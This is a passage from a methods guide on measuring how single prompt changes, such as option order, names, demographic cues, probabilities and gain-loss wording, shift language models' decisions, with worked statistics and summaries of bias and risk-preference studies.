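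A constant preference for one position creates a shift only when an option comes first more often in one condition than in the other. Suppose a model picks the gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, whoever owns the money. If the gamble comes first in 60% of the "own money" runs and 40% of the "client's money" runs, the choice rates will be 74% and 66%, an 8-point shift caused by order alone.

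Counterbalancing keeps a model's bias toward a position or label from skewing the results by presenting each option equally often in each position and under each label, in both versions of the test. With two options, that takes four layouts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study of forced choices between moral wrongs, calls presenting both orders standard practice. According to GYROval, neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes the bias. GYROval describes rearranging the options as the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers.

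Newer models still have these biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the action. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, its bias was 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

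Balancing order and wording did not always remove bias. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias on the yes/no questions, but when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured the option that affirmed the question, with a strength of 0.42. A choice between two described actions, such as the certain $400 and the gamble, avoids this problem because neither option means "yes".

Huang also found that these biases were largest when a model was nearly undecided and disappeared when it had a clear preference. So if the factor moves the model towards or away from a tie, the biases may not cancel out between the two versions. Averaging over balanced layouts reduces this problem, and reporting the shift separately for each layout would reveal it. As an alternative, Huang let the model answer in its own words and had a second model record the decision. Two models used as recorders agreed on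 99.3% of the answers.

### Many runs or many scenarios

The 385 runs establish a shift for one scenario in one wording. A claim about investment decisions in general needs many scenarios, because the effect of a factor may differ between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise due to a model's varying answers to one question and noise due to the choice of questions. More runs of the same scenario reduce only the first kind of noise.

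For n scenarios with K runs of each version, the variance of the average shift (the square of its standard error) is:

(variance of the shift between scenarios + average variance from single runs / K) / n

The next table applies this to a budget of 2,000 runs, assuming choice rates near 50% and a true shift that varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Scenarios | Runs of each version per scenario | True standard error | Standard error if all runs count as independent |
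|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.1 points | 2.2 points |

The last column shows the result of treating a thousand runs as a thousand participants, the error Lin warned about. With one scenario, its 2.2 points understate the uncertainty about investment decisions in general by a factor of nine, though they would be correct for a claim about that scenario alone.

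Good scenarios take time to write, so a thousand may be unrealistic. Running each one only once also doesn't show which scenarios respond to the factor. A hundred scenarios with ten runs of each version is a reasonable compromise. Repeated runs help most when the model's answers vary a lot and the effect is similar across scenarios. In an example with 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for a reliable result if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. The same logic applies to two versions of a prompt.

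The analysis then has to treat each scenario as one unit. A common method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the average shift each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Huang's 1.35 million trials likewise count as no more than 18 independent dilemmas.

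Paraphrases belong in the same cluster as the scenario they restate. Kaplan used six for most questions and kept them together in the bootstrap. In a single-factor pair, each paraphrase has to change both versions in the same way, or the wording becomes a second factor. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they left out variation due to prompt wording and to the model that graded the answers. Collecting more data in the same way made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one wording.

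Researchers can check the whole procedure by analysing two batches of the same prompt as if they were different versions. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations. On one set of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

### Several tests and null results

A researcher who tests 20 factors that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" shift. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.

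Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Four are below 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It accepts two of these results and limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the p-values, in the same order, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and accepts every result up to the last one within its threshold. It accepts three results here and limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, which suits a broad search for factors worth testing again.

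The correction for multiple tests has to cover every test the researcher ran, including those that found nothing. Which tests are counted can change the result. Morla and colleagues report four results that survive a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Six survive under their original plan, which would have counted some overlapping data twice, and three survive under a stricter correction.

A shift that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Suppose a model picks the gamble in 50% of 100 runs of one version and 51% of 100 runs of the other. The 90% confidence interval for the shift runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 13, so the test has ruled out very little. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 5.

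An equivalence test formalizes this comparison. The researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the whole 90% interval lies within that range. The interval from the 1,000 runs narrowly fits, but the interval from the 100 runs does not. The researcher should set the range before the first run, because someone who has already seen the interval can choose a range that contains it.

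## What does changing a name change?

Changing a name changes everything a model associates with it, as well as the gender or race the researcher had in mind. It can also change the meaning of the rest of the scenario. Both problems affect a dating scenario that Gu and colleagues wrote to test whether the decision-maker's gender influences a model's choice of partner. The model plays an attractive person who earns $80,000 a year and chooses between two candidates:

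| Chooser | Option A: average looks, $90,000 a year | Option B: very attractive, $70,000 a year | GPT-4.1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | Veronica | Flora | B |
| Kate | David | Jason | A |

GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive candidate as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it wrote that an attractive, financially stable person would value compatibility and long-term security, without mentioning gender. Gu and colleagues conclude that gender was the real cause and that a reasonable-sounding justification hid it.

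The model's argument from compatibility doesn't explain why it chose differently for Kate and Peter, because they have the same looks and income and see the same two profiles. But the fact that it didn't mention gender isn't evidence that gender was the cause. In a new session, the model would have been explaining one answer without knowing that another version existed. Finding the cause requires comparing how often the model makes each choice in different versions.

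### Separating the chooser from the candidates

Replacing only Peter with Kate would have a woman choosing between two women, which would turn an opposite-sex couple into a same-sex one. Gu and colleagues kept the couple opposite-sex by changing the two candidates' names too, so their pair differs in three names and can't isolate the effect of the chooser's gender.

At least two stereotypes would produce the answers they saw. One is that men care more about looks and women care more about money. The other is that looks matter more in a woman and money matters more in a man, whoever is choosing. To tell them apart, the researcher needs the two missing versions, in which Peter chooses between the men and Kate chooses between the women. Suppose the model picks the more attractive candidate at these rates:

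| | Veronica and Flora | David and Jason |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter chooses** | 80% | 75% |
| **Kate chooses** | 35% | 30% |

Changing Peter to Kate lowers the rate by 45 points with either set of candidates. Changing the women to men lowers it by 5 points with either chooser. In this example, the chooser accounts for nearly all of the 50-point difference between the original two versions. If the 75% and the 35% were swapped, the candidates would account for 45 points and the chooser for 5, but the results for the original two versions would be the same.

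The four versions also show whether the model treats same-sex couples differently. Here it does not, because the average rate is 55% for both the same-sex and the opposite-sex versions. If those averages differed, the effect of changing the chooser would depend on the candidates' sex, and the researcher should report that effect separately for male and female candidates.

Flora is always the very attractive woman, so a model that preferred the name Flora would appear to prefer good looks. Swapping the candidates' profiles in half of the runs prevents this. Removing the candidates' names would not solve the original problem, because the model might assume that Peter is choosing between women and that Kate is choosing between men.

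### What a name signals

A name is a bundled cue, meaning it signals several things at once. "Kate" suggests a woman, but it may also suggest an age, a social class or a nationality. Researchers can test for this by asking about names without any profile, as Morla and colleagues did for the 30 names in their study of hiring, lending and medical decisions. They showed the full names to four models from three developers and to ten volunteers. In the table, "Black-coded" names are those chosen to suggest a Black person, and likewise for the other groups.

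| Reading of the names | Models | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Race as intended | 100% on all four | 100% |
| Black-coded names read as lower status | From none to 93%, depending on the model | 56% |
| White-coded names read as lower status | None | None |
| Hispanic-coded names read as foreign-born | 70% on Llama, 100% on Qwen | 95% |

The names therefore conveyed race reliably, but what else they conveyed depended on the model. On the model with the 93% figure, a gap between White-coded and Black-coded names could easily be a response to class. That explanation is less plausible for Qwen, which read none of the Black-coded names as lower status. A gap involving Hispanic-coded names could reflect ideas about immigrants, and Morla and colleagues decline to interpret any such result as an effect of race. The volunteers also found Black-coded names less familiar, rating them 3.01 on average,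 compared with 3.95 for both White-coded and Hispanic-coded names. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so these figures may not hold for the general public.

In all four of the team's hiring results that remained significant after correction, names suggesting a white man received the lowest scores. The researchers had assumed that White-coded names were the easiest to pronounce, which would have ruled out pronunciation as the cause. But the volunteers in the check rated them the hardest, mainly because of names such as Geoffrey Schroeder. With everyone called Schroeder removed, three of the four results kept the same direction, which is weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation.

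A model can also have a strong association with a name without acting on it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of them associated with the country's elite. In one task, each model divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a person with a given surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status backgrounds 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap was just as large between elite and rare surnames, so the model was not simply responding to unusual names.

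The same models then scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Changing a common surname to an elite one moved Gemini's average score by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the difference was small enough to count as practically zero, and in the other three it was borderline or too uncertain to judge. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. Researchers can use a perception check to find out what else a name might signal, but they need to measure decisions to learn whether the name affects them.

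This study also included applicants with no name. Qwen 3.7 Max scored the same profiles 2.7 to 5.8 points lower when they had a surname, whether it was elite, common or rare. A version without a name is therefore not a neutral baseline, because comparing it with a named version measures the effect of including a name at all.

### Names, labels, chat history and dialect

If a name worked only by identifying a group, other cues for the same group should change a model's answers in the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. Fictional users asked for medical, legal or salary advice on questions where race and gender should make no difference.

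The researchers used four types of cue. Two were short notes placed before the question, one giving the user's first name and the other a label such as "Black male". The third was an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group. The fourth, used only for race, was the question rewritten in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans.

For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then calculated how closely the changes caused by two cues matched across all the questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that both cues raised and lowered the same answers in the same proportions. For race, the average correlations were:

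| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other types of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The lists may agree at 0.99 mainly because each adds a note containing a name, since changes produced by Black-coded and White-coded names also correlated at about 0.99. The lists may therefore not convey race equally well. The explicit labels came in the same kind of note, which may account for part of the 0.84. The type of cue mattered more than the group it stood for. Across all cue types, changes for Black and White users given the same cue correlated at 0.98, while changes for the same group given different cues correlated at only 0.66.

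The differences between groups varied in size and direction. In eight of the nine combinations of three kinds of advice and three models, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender cues also gave opposite results in eight of the nine. A researcher who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely gave a different result from the majority, but that doesn't make them correct, because there is no true effect of race to check them against.

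Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model does not identify the user's group from it. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo2 never answered "Black" for questions in the dialect, yet dialect caused larger differences in its answers than in those of the other two models. The rewriting changes the grammar and vocabulary of the whole question, and a model can respond to those directly. The comparison also uses only the original question in standard English, with no White-coded dialect. It therefore measures the effect of phrasing, which matters to people who speak this way but is not the same as an effect of race.

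The guesses also show that the result of a perception check depends on how the researcher asks. GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their first names in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list, and LLaMA-3.1 8B in 4.7% to 11.2%. The names that Morla and colleagues tested had a perfect score, but they included surnames and appeared on their own. Tonneau and colleagues placed the name before an unrelated question and allowed the answer "Unknown", which is closer to what the model encounters in the test itself.

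Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested seven mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini. They too found that the choice of cue could change which groups appeared to differ, and that explicit labels tended to produce larger differences than subtler cues. Because no name reliably identifies a non-binary person, they used names common to both men and women and called the group "unisex" rather than "non-binary".

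### An audit of pain treatment

Explicit labels might also hide a bias. Developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, so a model might treat "a Black woman" fairly but disadvantage someone called Lakisha Washington. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested this possibility in medicine, where patients from racial minorities in the United States receive less pain treatment than white patients.

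The researchers began with six emergency and post-operative cases and four models small enough to run on a single workstation. Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name and age, with two names for each of the eight groups. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers compared each group's results with those of White men.

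A pilot version also included the patient's own pain rating. The models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, which left almost no opportunity for a name to affect them. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

The runs were paired by sampling seed, a number that determines the random draws a model uses to pick its words. Two versions that share a seed are less likely to differ by luck, because chance affects both in a similar way, and the noise floor has to account for this. With explicit labels, changing the patient's identity changed Gemma 3's decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs with the same seed. Rerunning an identical prompt with a different seed changed the decision in 17.9% of pairs. These figures aren't comparable, because only the first comes from runs with shared random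 draws. When both the identity and the seed changed, the rate was 19.3%, close to the 17.9% noise floor.

No group differed significantly from white men in either condition. When the prompts used names, however, Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men. Each group had two names. On average, the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other white man. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for white men, Gemma 3 would have appeared to favour every other group. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it might be due to chance.

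They then extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. They ran 17 of the configurations on another 50 cases, using ten names per group. A clinician had written these cases for an earlier dataset called Q-Pain. They collected 58,080 responses between 5 and 7 November 2026. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

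How much this rules out depends on the outcome. The table covers 238 comparisons per outcome on the 50 clinician-written cases. The last column gives the smallest range, in either direction, that the data could confirm for every comparison.

| Outcome | Comparisons confirmed within a narrow range | Range that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
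| High dose | 222 within 10 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

Any bias in the pain ratings was therefore tiny. The opioid results are much less certain, and the original six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Several models also offered opioids to nearly everyone. In 9 of the 17 configurations, the model offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time, so no other group's rate could be much higher.

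Six differences did survive a weaker correction that treated each configuration separately. All of them favoured Black patients and came from prompts with explicit labels. But when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered without reasoning, it rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names. Only the first difference was significant, although the two are almost the same size. A significant result for labels but not for names therefore doesn't show that models respond differently to them. To claim that, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects directly.

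The name condition also had weaknesses. Young and Matthews did not check what race people associate with the Hispanic and Asian names they used. In the Q-Pain cases, pronouns still revealed the patient's sex, so those prompts tested names only as a cue for race. Every answer had to fit a short fixed format, so the tests may have missed biases that would appear in longer free-form advice.

### Earlier audits that found effects

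Older studies often found that names or labels mattered. The 2021 study that introduced the Q-Pain cases reported differences in treatment by race and gender for GPT-2 and GPT-3. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first released in 2024) tested 40 names in 42 prompts, with 100 runs of each combination. Its main model was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts asked for a number, such as a first offer for a used bicycle, the odds of winning an election or a starting salary.

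In most scenarios, names associated with white men led to the most favourable answers and names associated with Black women to the least favourable. For example, sellers with Black-coded names received lower offers for bicycles and cars. The main exception was a basketball scenario, which favoured Black players. Salinas and colleagues used 20 first names for each race, which let them show that a few unusual names were not responsible for the pattern.

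Newer models may be less biased, but the two audits used tasks too different to show this. When a prompt asks what to offer for a bicycle and gives only the seller's name, the model has little else to use. When Salinas and colleagues added a relevant figure, such as the bicycle's estimated value, most of the gaps disappeared. The pain cases included symptoms and often vital signs, which left less for the model to guess. Running the old prompts on new models would help show whether the models or the tasks explain the different results. Young and Matthews also cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which no planned name comparison remained significant after correction.

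### Choosing the names and wording the claim

The number of names limits how precisely a test can measure the effect of a group. Suppose that choice rates vary between names within the same group, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each of two groups has m names, the standard error that this variation alone adds to the difference between them is:

√(2 × 5² / m)

That is 7.1 points with one name per group, 5.0 with two and 2.2 with ten. Repeating runs with the same names does not reduce it. Two names can reveal a problem like the one with Greg Baker, but they are too few to estimate how much results vary from name to name. Ten or more per group is better, and the analysis should treat each name as a unit, as it does each scenario. Morla and colleagues also recalculated their results with each name left out in turn, which shows whether a single name accounts for the difference.

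The names in a pair should differ as little as possible. For a test of gender, both versions can use the same surname, so only the first name changes. For a test of race, the researcher can look for names with similar perceived status, age and familiarity, using ratings from both people and the model under test. The ratings should come from separate sessions. Stating the person's job or income may also reduce guessing about class, though it adds another detail to the scenario.

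A second type of cue tests whether the result depends on names. In the dating scenario, "You are a woman" could replace "You are Kate" in every version. If both cues produce a similar shift, gender becomes a more plausible explanation, because a plain label does not suggest a particular age or class. If the shifts differ, the researcher should report them separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, since an average would hide the difference. For a company auditing its own product, the most useful cue is the one the model will receive from customers.

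A claim about the effect of changing a name should cover only the cues tested. GPT-4.1's two answers show only that its choice differed between a version in which Peter chose between two women and one in which Kate chose between two men. Repeated runs of all four versions could support a claim about replacing Peter with Kate. Testing many pairs of names could extend that claim to male and female names, and similar results with explicit gender labels would support a claim about gender as these prompts express it. Salinas and colleagues likewise describe their results as effects of names rather than of race. They argue that this narrower finding can still matter in law, because some US rules on employment, credit and housing prohibit practices that disadvantage one group without good reason, even if the decision never refers to race.

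## What does changing a probability or a number change?

Changing a probability always changes something else, either the average outcome or the size of the possible outcomes. This makes it harder to interpret a pair of prompts that Gu and colleagues wrote to test how uncertainty affects a moral choice. In both versions, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves. In one version, swerving strikes two other people, and in the other it has a 50% chance of striking them.

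Making the outcome uncertain also halves the average number of people that swerving would strike, from two to one. If a model swerves more often in the uncertain version, the reason might be the uncertainty, or only that the model favours fewer casualties.

The uncertain version also says that the five pedestrians will be hit "with 100% certainty", and the other version does not. An easy fix is to use the phrase in both and give the certain version "a 100% chance of striking two other people". The change in the average is harder to fix.

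### Choosing what to hold constant

Halving the probability of harm also halves the average number of people struck, unless the number at risk is doubled. A 50% chance of striking four people gives the same average as striking two for certain, but raises the worst case from two to four.

| Result of swerving | Average number struck | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes two for certain | 2 | 2 |
| 50% chance of striking two | 1 | 2 |
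| 50% chance of striking four | 2 | 4 |
| Strikes either one or three, with equal chances | 2 | 3 |
| Strikes one for certain | 1 | 1 |

No rewording avoids this. If a loss of size L happens with probability p, and nothing happens otherwise, the average loss is:

average = p × L

When p changes, L and the average can't both stay the same. More generally, making a certain outcome uncertain while keeping its average always makes the worst case worse, because an uncertain outcome that averages two must include some chance of more than two. To keep the average at two, L has to be 2/p, which grows as p falls and exceeds five once p is below 40%. Swerving could then hit more people than staying on course.

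The researcher therefore has to decide which quantity to hold constant and report the choice. Keeping L at two measures the effect of making the same accident less likely. Keeping the average at two measures the combined effect of uncertainty and a worse possible outcome. Running both comparisons is more informative. Suppose a model swerves in 40% of runs when two people are certain to be struck, 70% when there is a 50% chance of striking two, and 45% when there is a 50% chance of striking four. Changing from two certain victims to a 50% chance of four raises the rate by only 5 points. Halving the number at risk from four to two raises it by another 25.

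Gu and colleagues' prompts already include another comparison in which the average number of people struck stays the same. In one prompt, swerving strikes one person for certain, which is the same average as a 50% chance of striking two.

Whether two options have the same average also depends on the unit. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models manage a teachers' pension fund. One version offered a choice between a certain return of 7% a year for a decade and equal chances of 12% or 2% a year for the decade. Both options average 7% a year, but after ten years each dollar grows to $1.97 in the certain fund and to an average of $2.16 in the uncertain one. The certain fund would have to return 8.0% a year to match that.

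Two options with the same average payout in dollars may not be equally valuable, because a second $50 may be worth less to someone than the first. Choosing the certain option could reflect this rather than a dislike of risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations.

### Why two levels are not enough

Gu and colleagues also varied the number of people in the car's way without adding uncertainty. GPT-4.1 swerved to save five pedestrians when this would strike one person, but not when it would strike two. The researchers suggest that the greater harm may have crossed a threshold. Repeated runs could confirm the difference between one and two, but would not show what happens at other numbers. This table gives swerve rates for three invented models.

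| People struck by swerving | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that minimises the number struck | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Model that accepts one victim at most | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model that changes gradually | 90% | 75% | 55% | 35% | 20% | 10% |

Testing only one and two victims would make the model that minimises casualties look insensitive to numbers, and testing only two and four would do the same for the model that accepts at most one victim. A sweep avoids this by varying one number over many levels and plotting the choice rate at each. It should include levels close to where the answer given by a principle would change. For example, *Pull or Not to Pull?*, a 2025 comparison of models on trolley problems, includes a dilemma with five people on one track and four on the other.

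The researcher can vary the probability or amounts in a lottery in the same way. In Gu and colleagues' choice between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, both options have the same average payoff. Even a slight preference for certainty, or a habit of choosing the certain option in a tie, could therefore make a model take the $50 every time. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models took the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials with equal averages. This shows that most of the models leaned toward the certain option, but not how much average payoff they would give up for it.

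Mikaelson and colleagues measured a model's attitude to risk by offering it a choice between a certain amount of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average. They varied the certain amount from 5 to 15 tokens and ran each amount 50 times. They then fitted a curve to the choice rates to find the certain amount at which the model would choose each option half the time. This amount is called the certainty equivalent, and a value below 10 tokens indicates risk aversion.

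The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as risk-neutral because the levels were one token apart. A model that gambles rather than take 9 tokens but accepts 10 has a switch point of about 9.5 on the curve. If GPT-4.1 treated dollars like tokens, it would value Gu and colleagues' $100 gamble at about $38, well below the $50 on offer.

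In most of the newest models, the choice rate jumped from one extreme to the other between neighbouring amounts, though Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed more gradually in several conditions. When the choice rate jumps like this, a test with only two amounts gives a shift of nearly 0 or nearly 100 points, depending on whether the jump falls between them. When testing a second factor, such as the wording, comparing switch points is more informative than comparing choice rates at one amount.

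A sweep can also reveal a reversal. Suppose a model takes the $100 gamble in 75% of runs when the alternative is a certain $40, 30% when it is $50, and 75% when it is $60. Testing only $40 and $60 would show no shift. The model may respond differently at $50 because a choice between $50 and an even chance of $100 resembles a textbook question. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that models' written reasoning often drew on economics literature when a task resembled a well-known experiment. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded curves with clear reversals, including several from Qwen3-8B, because their method assumes a single switch point.

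Each level of a sweep should normally have its own conversation, since seeing the full list of amounts may influence the answer. Showing the eleven amounts together rather than separately changed Claude Opus 5's switch point by 1.46 tokens, but did not change those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

Sweeping a probability still changes the averages. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) describes a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one pays 6 with probability p and 8 otherwise, and the riskier one pays 1 with probability p and 20 otherwise. Their averages are:

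safer = 8 − 2p

riskier = 20 − 19p

The two options' average payoffs are equal when p is 12/17, or about 0.71. Each rise of 10 percentage points in p lowers the safer option's average by 0.2 and the riskier option's by 1.9. The switch point therefore shows how the model trades average payoff against risk, not how it responds to probability alone.

### Separating the average from the spread

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the average and spread of a gamble separately, combining four averages, from $4 to $200, with four spreads. Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes. The table shows some of their results, converted to certainty equivalents in dollars.

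| Equally likely outcomes | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Llama 4 Maverick | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $8 | $4 | $3.80 | $3.62 | $3.40 | $2.75 |
| $170 or $230 | $200 | $199 | $198 | $192 | $182 |
| $0 or $400 | $200 | $190 | $165 | $123 | $65 |

The two $200 gambles differ only in spread. Opus 5 gave up about $2 of average value to avoid the narrow gamble and $35 to avoid the wide one. The wide $200 gamble is the $4 gamble with both outcomes multiplied by 50, so comparing them shows the effect of the stakes. GLM-5.2 valued the $4 gamble at 69% of its average and the wide $200 gamble at 32%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are slightly below the averages, probably because of the gaps between the guaranteed amounts on offer.

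A separate test raised a gamble's average from $10 to $10 million, keeping the outcomes 50% above and below it. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell from about 5% below the average to about 15% below. GPT-5.6 Sol's started at the average and ended about 8% below. Llama 4 Maverick's stayed within 4% of the average throughout, although the model had been much more cautious about the wide $200 gamble. The narrower spread may explain part of this difference. The prompt also stated the average, so a model could answer by comparing two numbers. Omitting it would test whether a model takes the average into account unprompted.

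### Choosing, betting and pricing

A change in probability can leave the choice rate unchanged because the rate is already near 100%. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a coin in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players guessed the colour of the box and bet on their guess. As the split between colours went from 6:4 to 9:1, all five models kept choosing the more common colour almost every time, so their choices alone showed no effect of the odds.

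The odds had more room to affect the size of the bet. People bet about a quarter of their points at 6:4 and much more as the odds improved. The models adjusted less, with o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 betting around 90% at every split. They may still have taken the odds into account. If a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, the average gain is (2p − 1) times the stake, where p is the chance of being right. This is positive whenever p is above one half, so a player who maximises the average gain should bet as much as possible at every split. This rule doesn't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30%.

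Asking a model to price gambles instead of choosing between them can reverse its apparent preference. An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. An experiment from May 2026 used 28 pairs of gambles that set a likely small prize against an unlikely large one, with equal or fairly similar averages. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between the two gambles in one session and gave a selling price for each in separate sessions. The experiment took 25,920 calls, including eight further pairs as a check, and used three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions.

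In the main format, the choice and the prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The usual pattern was to choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. This pattern accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points at the lowest settings and 25.4 of the 30.7 at the highest.

Random variation also produces disagreement, as it does in a flip rate. If a model chooses the safer gamble in half of its runs and prices it higher in half, independent answers will disagree half the time, even though the two questions give the same overall result. The absolute difference between the choice rate and the pricing rate is the minimum possible disagreement. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest, so chance can't explain most of the result. The models rarely contradicted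 themselves in the eight check pairs, where one gamble was plainly better.

One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability, while stating a price draws attention to the prize because the price and the prize are both in dollars. The experiment did not test this, but if it is right, raising the prize could increase the price a model states without changing its choice. Researchers should therefore not treat a switch point from repeated choices as interchangeable with a price the model states directly.

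### Same numbers, different words

Replacing a $50 gain with a $50 loss changes a number, and therefore the outcome. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) varied payoffs in this way, using gains, losses and mixtures of the two at seven sizes from 20 to 200. A change of wording is supposed to keep the outcomes the same. For example, "100 of 300 patients survive" should mean the same as "200 of 300 patients die". Even so, people tend to prefer the certain option when the text describes gains and the gamble when it describes losses.

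Gu and colleagues' disease prompts may not pass that test. In one version, the certain treatment means "100 individuals are saved", and in the other "200 individuals die". Neither the introduction nor the certain option gives the total of 300 patients, so the model has to work it out from the gamble, which saves all 300 with a probability of one third. If a model reads the two statements as "at least 100 are saved" and "at least 200 die", the certain treatment looks better in the first version than in the second. The model's choices would then shift in the usual direction even if it had no bias towards either wording.

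The repair is to state the total in the introduction and complete both descriptions:

- "Exactly 100 individuals are saved and 200 are not saved."
- "Exactly 200 individuals die and 100 do not die."

In a separate session, a tester can check whether the model gives the same number of deaths for both versions. If the shift disappears once both outcomes are named, the missing information probably contributed to it, although naming them also weakens the contrast in wording.

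Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this kind of wording in four scenarios that did state a total. Their original scenarios described an outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses. To separate the effect of wording from that of topic, they also wrote a version of each scenario with the opposite wording. With 120 runs per wording, all six models chose the certain option less often when the text described losses. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. It also varied between the original wording and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

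When models could read up to four cards of extra information before choosing, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4. But most of the cards listed drawbacks of the gamble, so they may have pushed the model towards the certain option without making it less sensitive to wording. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand note that "200 people are saved" and "400 people will die" may not read as exact complements even when the total of 600 is stated.

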